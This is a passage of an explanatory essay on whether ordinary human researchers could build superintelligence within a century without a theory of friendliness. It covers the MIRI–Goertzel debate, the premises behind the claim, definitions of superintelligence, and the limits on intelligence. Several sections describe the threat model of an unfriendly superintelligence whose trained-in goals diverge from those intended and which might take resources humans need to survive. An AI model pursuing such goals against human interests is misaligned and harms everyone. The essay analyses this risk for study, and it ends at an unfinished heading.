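# Could human researchers build superintelligence within a century without a theory of friendliness?

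## The claim, where it came from and the argument behind it

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a coordinated group of copies of one, that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A friendliness theory is an account of how to give an AI goals that are good for humans and keep those goals stable as the AI grows more capable. From about 2008 to 2013, writers at the Singularity Institute, a small research non-profit in California, argued with their critics over whether superintelligence could arrive before such a theory. The question here is whether ordinary research groups, made up of people with ordinary human brains, could build a superintelligence within about a century without a friendliness theory.

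If nobody could build a superintelligence without a theory of friendliness, most of the danger would be avoided, because any group that built one would already know how to make it safe. If the theory is optional, people who intend no harm could build a superintelligence before the theory is ready. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), who founded the institute, granted that the friendliness problem might be beyond humans, but thought it more likely that a solution exists and that nobody will get round to finding it in time. He doubted that late funding would help, and expected that a sudden hundred million dollars would mostly lead a thousand scientists to reword their grant proposals. He cited the "ten-year rule", a finding that nobody does outstanding work in a field with less than about ten years of effort, and concluded that people who might make progress on the theory had to start training years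 before their work was urgently needed.

The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, published that year, its staff wrote that they worried less about bad people building AI than about nobody knowing how to build a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences.

### Training, alignment and the intelligence explosion

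Developers do not write a present-day AI system line by line, as a programmer writes payroll software. They write a fairly short program that lays out a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Then they run a training procedure that sets those numbers. For a language model, the procedure feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word fragment with the fragment that really follows, and boils the mismatch down to a single number, the loss. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

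θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

θ stands for the list of parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the step size. Training repeats this step over trillions of fragments. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and a similar adjustment makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

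Developers choose the data and the scoring, and the training procedure finds parameters that score well. Nobody writes the system's goals into those parameters, and nobody can yet reliably read the goals from them. In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, posted in 2011, before the current systems existed, Salamon and Muehlhauser, who took part in the original debate, called an AI transparent if its programmers wrote the code explicitly and largely understood it. They called an AI opaque if its creators could not see into it, which is true of today's leading systems.

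Alignment is the current name for the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend, rather than similar goals that happened to score well in training. Yudkowsky's older term was "Friendly AI", which he used for both the techniques and a machine built with them. Alignment work differs from a theory of friendliness, which would explain in general why an improvement in a model's behaviour should survive a large jump in capability. Developers can, and many do, improve a model's behaviour by trial and error, testing and retraining, without such an explanation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues against what it describes as a common view among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment.

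The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its standard form in 1965, in a passage that MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* reprints. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Later writers call this process, in which AI systems improve their successors, recursive self-improvement.

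Good's argument relies heavily on his definition, which guarantees that the machine designs better than humans do, but not that each round of improvement is as large or as quick as the one before. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues acknowledged this in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), writing that every advance makes AI better at finding further advances, but that the easy improvements come first and the remaining ones may be harder. They still expected the explosion to be fast. One reason was that if software is the bottleneck, then by the time somebody solves it there may be a glut of computers on which to run many copies at high speed. Another was that humans are only the first species able to produce a technological civilisation, and possibly the dumbest one that could, so there is no reason to expect progress to stop near the human level.

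### From Yudkowsky's chapter to Goertzel's complaint

According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. He claims most plainly that AI could arrive without a theory of friendliness in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted by August 2006 and published in 2008 in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes.

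The chapter tells a story of how the machine could come first. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, by keeping chance mutations that worked. Yudkowsky proposed that researchers might produce AI in a similar way, by accumulating working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combined system works. He compared them to alchemists, who knew why they wanted gold but not why a given sequence of reagents should produce it. In his story, the researchers also believe, on equally thin grounds, that their creation will be friendly. He blamed the resulting catastrophe on that belief, writing that ignorance of how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in people who know they are ignorant.

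In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson also debated Yudkowsky at length on a blog, mainly over whether a single project could leap ahead of the rest of the world. MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, the scenario Yudkowsky defended in those years was that a small team would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little computing power. The question about a century is much less demanding, because the answer would also be yes if ten large companies reached superintelligence by improving their products every year until 2090.

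Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, challenged the claim in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, published on October 29, 2010. He had held the title of Director of Research at the institute while it helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human thought. He was answering commenters who had read about his current work and told him they hoped it would fail, because they believed that building an AGI without a proof of friendliness amounted to killing everyone. The "Scary Idea", in his wording, was that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for provably non-dangerous AGI is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. Goertzel reported that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument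 for this anywhere.

So Goertzel put together an argument himself, from four premises. The first is that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. The second is that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift into something with little respect for them. The third is that a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself massively and humans have little hope of stopping it, is fairly likely once AI passes some level of intelligence. The fourth is that a hard takeoff from any AI without a provably friendly design will very probably end in a system that does not respect humans' right to exist. Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible but was much less persuaded by the others. Human values had changed throughout history and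 seemed robust to him. He expected the path to a hard takeoff to be somewhat gradual, and he thought nobody yet knew enough to estimate the odds of different outcomes. He wanted researchers to build early systems, including "artificial toddlers", study their ethics as well as their cognition, and develop a theory from the results.

The complaint was fair, and readers of LessWrong, the forum where much of the institute's following gathered, took it up within weeks. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation), a member asked for a concise chain of reasoning with probabilities that outsiders could replace with their own. Goertzel predicted in the discussion that a formal version of the argument would leave the probability of disaster spread so widely that nobody could confidently assert that AGI without a provably friendly design would almost certainly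 end badly, or that it almost certainly would not. Another commenter doubted that the exercise was worthwhile, because the inputs could only be order-of-magnitude guesses and publishing them would give opponents something to attack. A third listed questions on which people should state their positions, including how likely an AGI "developed without 'friendliness theory'" was to have values incompatible with human ones.

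Something closer to an explicit case followed over the next few years. The "within a century" timeframe comes from Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 draft of a chapter published in 2012. They argued that there is a "significant probability" humans will create human-level AI in that time, and that it is likely to lead rather quickly to superintelligence. By human-level AI they meant systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They declined to assume that Moore's law would continue or that progress would accelerate. They also warned that experts forecast badly and that anyone with a gut feeling about the date was probably wrong.

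In January 2012 Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, took up the disagreement with Goertzel in person. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) starts from their shared views, including the belief that humanity is on a risky course in any case. *Five theses* (2013) set out MIRI's views as numbered factual claims with two lemmas, beginning with the intelligence explosion, and MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) reduced the list to four premises. By 2013 the sense of a race had become a plan of work. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky explained that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own, that he did not expect this to change, and that the mission was therefore to "just go do it".

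### The six premises

MIRI's lists defend its mission as a whole. For the narrower claim about a century without a friendliness theory, the argument needs six premises.

1. **Superintelligence is possible.** Nothing in physics or in the nature of intelligence rules it out.
2. **Unenhanced humans are capable enough to reach it.** They may use any tools they like, but they need no intelligence amplification, that is, no biological or technical boost to their own minds.
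3. **Reaching it needs no friendliness theory.** Researchers can get the capability without knowing how to choose the goals or keep them stable.
4. **The inputs will arrive within a century.** These include computing power, algorithms, data and money.
5. **Nothing stops the work.** No war, collapse or enforced ban keeps people from finishing it.
6. **A superintelligence that people build this way would be unfriendly.** It would pursue goals that conflict with human interests, whether or not it bore anyone malice.

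Several of these can be traced to the institute's writing, though the match is sometimes loose. Yudkowsky wrote that "mere fallible humans" might succeed at building Friendly AI, but only once intelligence had ceased to be a mystery to them. He was describing a harder task than building superintelligence without friendliness, and the alchemists in his own story build their machine without understanding intelligence. He also expected AI to reach superintelligence before intelligence amplification did, arguing that it is easier to build a 747 from scratch than to scale up a bird. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it brings would make a treaty restricting the work difficult to enforce. MIRI named nuclear war, an asteroid impact and a stable worldwide totalitarian state as events that could prevent an intelligence explosion.

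The premises from possibility through to "nothing stops the work" make up the feasibility claim, and the premise about unfriendliness is the danger claim. A person can accept either claim without the other. Goertzel, who was trying to build advanced AI without a proof of friendliness, called the technology "near-inevitable" but rejected the idea that success would probably kill everyone. Someone else could believe that a superintelligence built without the theory would be lethal, but that no one will ever build one.

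Yudkowsky himself insisted on separating the claim that superintelligence is feasible from the claim that it would be dangerous. He gave the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" to the mistake of concluding that an AI will do something because it could, without asking whether it would have a motive. An example is arguing that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities. He also warned his own side against arguing from "a powerful AI could wipe out humanity" to "we should not build AI", which assumes that the AI would decide to do it. Evidence that machines are becoming more capable therefore supports the feasibility claim but barely changes the case for danger. The institute needed a separate argument for danger, and the 2010 paper based it on indifference. Human survival takes scarce resources, above all energy,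 and an AI might have other uses for them.

A second distinction, between "could" and "probably will", caused at least as much trouble. Goertzel accepted that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but he objected that showing this is possible is very different from showing it is likely. In the discussion of *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, one defender of the institute replied that possibility was enough, since good engineers design for the worst case. The response was that a sufficiently low probability becomes negligible compared with other risks and the opportunities to reduce them. Both arguments are reasonable, but they apply to different decisions. A mere possibility can justify precautions on a project, but the institute was asking for money, and a mere possibility can't show that this risk deserves funding ahead of others.

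"Probably will" is also much harder to earn, because all the premises have to hold together. The probability of the feasibility claim is a product,

P(1 to 5) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1 to 3) × P(5 | 1 to 4),

where each factor is the chance that a premise holds given that the earlier ones do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every factor is 0.9. The product is then 0.59, and a danger premise at 0.9 brings the whole argument down to 0.53. At 0.8 apiece the two figures are 0.33 and 0.26. A critic who made much of this in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* called the case for worrying about AI "strongly conjunctive".

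The arithmetic is right but easy to misuse. The factors are conditional, so someone who multiplies five separate doubts may be counting the same doubt several times. For example, if unenhanced humans are capable enough, the algorithms are also more likely to be found in time. A premise can also be true in any of many ways. Salamon and Muehlhauser relied on this when they called the intelligence explosion a "convergent" outcome, which, like the evolution of eyes, can happen by many paths. They claim a "significant probability", which is stronger than "could" and weaker than "probably will".

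A century counted from 2010 ends in 2110. Salamon and Muehlhauser applied their century to human-level AI, so the claim about superintelligence also requires the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to happen by then. MIRI's timelines have since become much shorter. In *The Problem* (2025), its staff wrote that they were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. The century claim is much weaker, and someone who thinks those dates are sixty years too early can still accept it.

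## What superintelligence means and whether it is possible

The usual meaning of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) paraphrases his definition as an intellect well above the human level in every domain of practical importance, including scientific creativity, social skill and general wisdom. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom hardly discusses what intelligence is and uses three different conceptions of it. A definition in terms of tasks avoids most of this problem because it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. To decide whether a system greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, one has to settle which tasks matter, how large a margin counts as great and which humans to compare it with.

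*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished: speed, collective and quality. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. According to Leo and Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom requires the group as a whole to vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Existing cognitive systems include companies and whole scientific fields, so this threshold is high. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks better, roughly as humans think better than other animals.

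These forms suit different jobs. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Bostrom expected the differences to matter less in the long run, because a superintelligence of any form could eventually build the others.

### Where human-level AI, SAR and TED-AI fall

Forecasters usually predict a milestone on the way to superintelligence or just past it, rather than superintelligence itself, and these milestones are far apart.

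*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses AGI for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Human-level AI, meaning a system that can do roughly everything a human professional can, is a higher bar. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines several higher levels. Its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) level is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Its Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

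The group puts superintelligence higher again. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a superintelligence leads the best humans by twice the margin by which the best humans lead the median professional. If M is the median professional's level at some task and B is the best human's, the threshold is

A = B + 2(B − M).

If the median professional scored 100 on some test and the best human 130, a superintelligence would need 190. Few real abilities can be measured on a scale where such gaps are meaningful, so the formula gives only a rough sense of how far a superintelligence would be above the best human.

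| Milestone | What the system has to do | Wording from |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Match the median human on most cognitive tasks | Genewein and colleagues |
| SAR | Replace the best human AI researchers | AI Futures Project |
| TED-AI | Beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |
| Superintelligence | Lead the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional | AI Futures Project |
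| Superintelligence, stricter | Outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, about ten times faster | Genewein and colleagues |

SAR fits awkwardly on this ladder because it covers only one profession. It belongs below TED-AI, which could do AI research along with everything else, though people disagree about how quickly SAR would lead to TED-AI.

Much of the disagreement over dates comes from forecasting different levels of capability. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that SAR would probably arrive during 2027, but put only 35 to 65 per cent on TED-AI by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, counts both as superintelligence, so a reader comparing his forecast with theirs could easily think they were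 about the same event. Comparing one person's forecasts over time can mislead for the same reason. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 30 per cent chance in 2018 to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, and the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) warns that the question he was answering could resolve before TED-AI exists.

Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Mowshowitz used the same definition of SAR as Lifland and colleagues, and put the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50 per cent.

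### Four hard cases

A chess engine does not count as superintelligence, because it beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reported that others had independently verified it and thought it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the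 Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Claude is a general system, so nobody can dismiss the proof as they can a chess engine's victories. But Claude still isn't a superintelligence. The proof is evidence of extraordinary ability at one kind of task, and the definition requires such ability at virtually all tasks. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can reject a bad step at once and the system can try again with almost no effort. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and the proof fits that description.

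A hundred thousand copies of an expert-level system might count as a superintelligence if they can work together. By dividing a problem among themselves, pooling what they learn and catching one another's mistakes, they could as a group greatly exceed any individual human at most tasks, which would meet the ordinary definition. Copies that only answer separate questions for separate customers would provide a lot of expert labour, but they would not be a superintelligence.

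A hundred thousand copies working at human speed may not meet the standard set by Genewein and colleagues. They ask for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in about a tenth of the time. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 expert-years. The copies would put in half of that in one year, so they would have to think at least twice as fast or coordinate much better than people do. It is uncertain whether they could coordinate that well. Commenters on *Superintelligence 5* argued over why science hasn't sped up in proportion to the number of scientists. One blamed organisation, because researchers can't absorb most of what their colleagues produce, and another blamed the depletion of easy discoveries. Copies that share memories could absorb each other's work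 more easily, but they would still face a shortage of easy discoveries.

A system might beat experts wherever somebody can check the answer, but be no better than they are at judging what is worth doing. It would fail the test, because choosing problems is a large part of most intellectual work. It might not even qualify as a SAR, because the AI Futures Project requires a SAR to match the top human researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

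Some evidence suggests that AI abilities do split along this line. The newsletter Turing Post describes ASI-Bench, a benchmark of sixty research projects from eleven sciences. AI systems received varying amounts of help, from a full written procedure down to just the goal and the data, and their scores collapsed without the procedure. However, in a model that Lifland and colleagues fitted to recent estimates of AI-driven acceleration, AI research taste in September 2026 is typically at about the level of a median researcher, which is well below the top but far from absent.

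Humans have a version of the same weakness. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who lists chess masters, physicists and weather forecasters among the professionals who gain real skill from experience, and clinical psychologists, stock brokers and intelligence analysts among those who do not. Weather forecasters repeat the same task and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts meet a new situation each time and may never find out. Training by feedback could therefore easily produce a machine that is brilliant at work whose results can be checked and mediocre at the rest. In some of the remaining fields, though, even the best humans are not very hard to surpass.

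### Why the human level is an unlikely ceiling

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible. His first claim is an objection to later premises, about whether researchers can find out how to build them and how long that will take. Only the second bears on whether superintelligence is possible.

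Human-level intelligence is certainly possible, because human brains have it, and they are physical objects that evolved without a designer. Anyone who denies that computers could also have it must hold that brains do something computers can't. Roger Penrose has suggested that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer could simulate. Few researchers accept this. Even if Penrose were right, his proposal would rule out digital computers but not machines that used the same physics as brains.

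*Superintelligence 5* lists Bostrom's reasons for expecting plenty of room above the human level. Electronic components switch about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster. Computers also don't have to fit inside a skull and can be as large as a building. These differences mean that biology is nowhere near the limits of hardware. They don't mean that a machine would think ten million times faster, since a brain makes up for slow neurons by running huge numbers of them at once.

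Copying may matter more, because engineers can duplicate an AI together with everything it has learned, pause it, restore it from a backup, or run a thousand instances for an afternoon. A human expert takes decades to train and can pass on that knowledge only by talking and writing. Genewein and colleagues add that identical copies can directly share what each has learned by averaging the adjustments that training makes to their parameters. Current systems already read several books in seconds and remember large parts of the internet.

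Sotala approached the question by looking at what limits the human brain. The width of the birth canal, the energy that neurons consume, the speed of nerve signals and the growing share of a larger brain taken up by wiring all seem to constrain human intelligence. These constraints are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be an odd coincidence if additional intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the human level.

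There is also a mathematical argument, although it proves less than it may appear to. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both among the authors of the DeepMind report, defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It treats all computable environments as hypotheses, updates their probabilities as observations come in, and plans against the resulting mixture. The human level has no special place on this scale, so the mathematics sets no limit there. But it doesn't show that anyone can build an agent that scores very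 high, because no computer can run AIXI, and the known brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for modest gains.

Any superintelligence would face limits. Signals can't travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, some problems have no efficient solution, and experiments on living organisms can't go faster than the organisms' biology allows. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge these limits but think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one considers collectives of AIs. That seems right, so of the factors multiplied together in the feasibility claim, the possibility of superintelligence should be the closest to 1.

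### Simulation, pattern recognition and the limits of prediction

Showing that superintelligence is possible in principle doesn't settle how much better than a human expert anything could be at the things that matter. A perfect player can't beat a competent adult at noughts and crosses, and perhaps some important fields are like that. Sotala investigated this by reviewing research on human expertise. According to that research, experts build up mental representations through practice and feedback, which let them recognise most situations at a glance. In unfamiliar situations, they mentally simulate what might happen next. A machine could be better than people at either skill.

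Human simulations are small. The psychologist Gary Klein found that they usually involve about three causal factors and six steps, probably because working memory can't hold more. Small improvements on this seem to pay well, and Sotala's main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that the psychologist Philip Tetlock entered in a forecasting contest. Its volunteers put probabilities on questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile by a certain date. The contest used the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question on which a forecaster gave probability p to the outcome that happened, the score is

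2(1 − p)²,

which is 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.5 for a coin toss. In the first year the best volunteers, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25, and the others scored 0.37. That is like giving the right answer 65 per cent every time instead of 57. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, equivalent to 81 per cent. They also did better at predicting events 300 days away than the others did at 100 days.

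The superforecasters listed many considerations and then weighed them by feel. One of them, asked whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production, ended a careful analysis with "feels no-ish, 80%". Sotala suggested that an AI could follow up each consideration in parallel, combine the results in one large explicit model and correct the model whenever it turned out wrong. He cautioned that human working memory may depend on skill at ignoring what is irrelevant, in which case adding memory chips would not enlarge it.

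How far pattern recognition could surpass human ability depends on how many patterns people have missed. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorology made it a field where experts do well, so a field that defeats today's experts may still be predictable. Within the human range, greater ability continues to bring better results. In a long-running study of gifted young people, 3.8 per cent of those in the bottom quarter of the top 1 per cent went on to earn patents, compared with 7.5 per cent of those in the top quarter and 19 per cent of a one-in-ten-thousand group. Opportunity probably explains part of the difference, and applying the trend to superintelligence is a long extrapolation because everyone in the study is within the human range. Sotala suggested that combining the learned intuition of neural networks with the strict checking of theorem provers might eventually give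 superhuman mathematical ability, and ten years later something close to that combination produced the Riemann proof.

Against all this, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued that uncertainty puts a limit on useful intelligence. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error in measuring the starting conditions grows exponentially. If the initial error is ε, the growth rate is λ and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

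T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

When errors grow exponentially, the range of a forecast increases only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty. No amount of intelligence can overcome this limit if the measurements don't contain the necessary information.

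Sotala accepted that forecasting has a limit but denied that it would stop an AI from surpassing humans. The superforecasters could predict events roughly three times as far ahead as other people without having nearly a thousand times more data, which suggests that most people were far from the limit. He concluded that an AI could not work out a master plan covering every contingency, as fictional geniuses do, but could still react to events and revise its plans faster and better than its opponents. The limit is most severe in long-range political forecasting, where Tetlock had earlier found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

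### Power instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the concept of superintelligence is a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with ancient ones. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they think an AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent than those people.

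*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, answers the objection that intelligence is too hard to define by borrowing a parody that "proves" no machine could be larger than a human. Size is hard to define too. Whether a long thin snake is larger than a person may depend on what one measures, but a jumbo jet is larger on any sensible measure. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, though there may be no answer to whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

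The reply succeeds on the point about measurement, because a system that wins by a wide margin at virtually every task is ahead however one weights the tasks. The point about power is better, but it concerns danger rather than possibility. A very capable system with no access to the world has little power, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI safe by controlling what it can access. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, which is most of what is required for the premise about possibility to hold.

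Superintelligence may be harder to achieve if machines must outperform humans who use AI, because those humans can draw on any machine's achievements. Genewein and colleagues considered a definition of this kind, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference. Chess has already reached that point, as Narayanan and Kapoor agree, since a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the engine. But they think few other real-world tasks are like chess, and that in many fields trained people are already close to the best possible performance because the rest depends on chance. They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

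Tetlock's results partly support each side. Superforecasters do much better than ordinary forecasters, so skill can go well beyond the usual human level. But one team already scores 0.07, so a superintelligence could improve on that by at most 0.07 on the same questions. Any large advantage in forecasting would have to come from harder or longer-range questions, and those may be the ones where chance most limits what anyone can predict.

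## Whether unenhanced human researchers are capable enough

Even if superintelligence is possible, it might be too hard for human researchers to build, as computers are for chimpanzees. The claim that humans could build it within a century assumes that a human-run program could succeed. Such a program is a research effort whose ideas and decisions come from biologically unenhanced humans, whatever tools they use.

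### What makes a program human-run

Enhanced people might do the work instead. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) lists genetic, pharmacological, surgical and even educational ways to improve a brain, as well as implants that replace or extend parts of it. Brain emulations might also do the work. These are computer simulations of brains, detailed enough to reproduce roughly how their owners would behave. A laboratory could run emulated physicists fast or in large numbers. Or AI systems might do the research themselves.

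For this question, it is more useful to count people who use tools as human and ask whether they still supply the ideas and make the decisions. Chalmers instead took present-day humans as the baseline and counted people with implants or "technologically extended minds" as artificial. An extended mind is a brain together with the tools it thinks with. On a broad reading, a programmer with a search engine would therefore count as artificial, and humans would have done hardly any AI research for decades.

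AI tools make it hard to judge whether unenhanced human researchers are capable enough. The share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to who runs a research program, even if AI writes all the code, runs every experiment and drafts the reports. Compilers have long written nearly all the instructions that computers execute, but people still run software companies. Better guides are who chooses the research questions and whether the humans or the AI could continue without the other.

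A director is making decisions if they read ten proposals from an AI, understand them and turn down seven, but not if they approve all ten because the AI is usually right. An outsider could tell the difference by checking how often people overrule the AI and whether the research goes better when they do.

Whether humans or AI are running a research program depends on which could carry on without the other. If the people would reach the same results a few years later without the AI, the AI is speeding up a human-run program. If they could no longer follow what the program was doing, it has stopped being human-run. If the work would continue about as well without the people, AI is running it. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) level comes close to this last case, so a program that has reached it has probably stopped being human-run, even if people keep their job titles and a veto.

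Humans can guide research that they couldn't finish without AI. Alpöge guided the approach in the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so that work looks human-run. But mathematicians without AI had failed to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so Alpöge probably couldn't have finished alone. A research program could remain only partly human-run for years.

The exact boundary matters less for the century claim than it might seem, because people don't have to do all the work. Chalmers points out that reaching superintelligence only requires a system that can design a better system than itself. In principle, that system could even start below the human level, although his clearest example was humans. Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that humans build and continues without them. So ordinary researchers are capable enough if they can get AI to the point where it can continue alone,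 even if they couldn't design a superintelligence themselves.

### Muehlhauser's asymmetry

In 2013 Muehlhauser discussed the unpleasant possibility that Friendly AI is so hard that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build it. In that case, a field of researchers with IQs between 130 and 170 could still build unfriendly AI, given a few more decades, a lot of computing power and plenty of trial and error.

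IQ tests usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If scores followed a bell curve all the way up, about one person in 44 would be above 130, one in 650,000 above 170 and one in 76 billion above 200. No test measures such extreme scores reliably, so these figures are rough. People in the lower range already work in research, but a team above 200 would require intelligence amplification, because probably nobody alive scores that high.

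Part of the asymmetry is a matter of logic. Anyone who can build a friendly superintelligence can build a superintelligence, so the friendly kind can't require less ability. Let q_U be the least ability that is enough for some superintelligence, and q_F the least that is enough for a friendly one. Researchers of ability q are dangerous when

q_U ≤ q < q_F.

This range could be wide, narrow or even empty, and logic alone doesn't put present-day researchers above q_U.

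Muehlhauser doubted that developing Friendly AI required IQs above 200. He thought that people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work it out in 50 to 150 years, if they tackled the right problems and weren't racing against efforts to build unfriendly AI, which is easier. If they failed, he expected it to be for lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves predictably with IQ beyond about 140. He knew too many very clever people who thought an AI devoted to maximising complexity would be a good outcome. His estimate is not very reassuring, because counting from 2013 it puts the solution between 2063 and 2163, and about half of that range falls after 2110.

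He gave no separate argument that ordinary researchers could build the unfriendly kind. The most obvious argument is that computing power can replace insight. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group on Bostrom's book, says that with more hardware, people will probably need less understanding to build machine intelligence and be more likely to use brute force.

The ability that a task demands depends on what earlier people have left behind. With free software and a rented processor, a student can now spend an afternoon training a network that the best researchers of 1990 could not have built. Yudkowsky joked about this as a "Moore's law of mad science". In the version that appears in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, the IQ someone needs to destroy the world falls by a point every eighteen months. At that rate, a threshold of 170 would fall to 130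 in sixty years. Nobody has measured such a rate, and there is no reason to expect a steady one.

A threshold for individual IQ is also a misleading way to judge what a field can do. Companies make millions of modern processors, though nobody understands every part of one. Thousands of ordinary researchers who keep and share what works can get results that none of them could have reached alone.

### Making people smarter first

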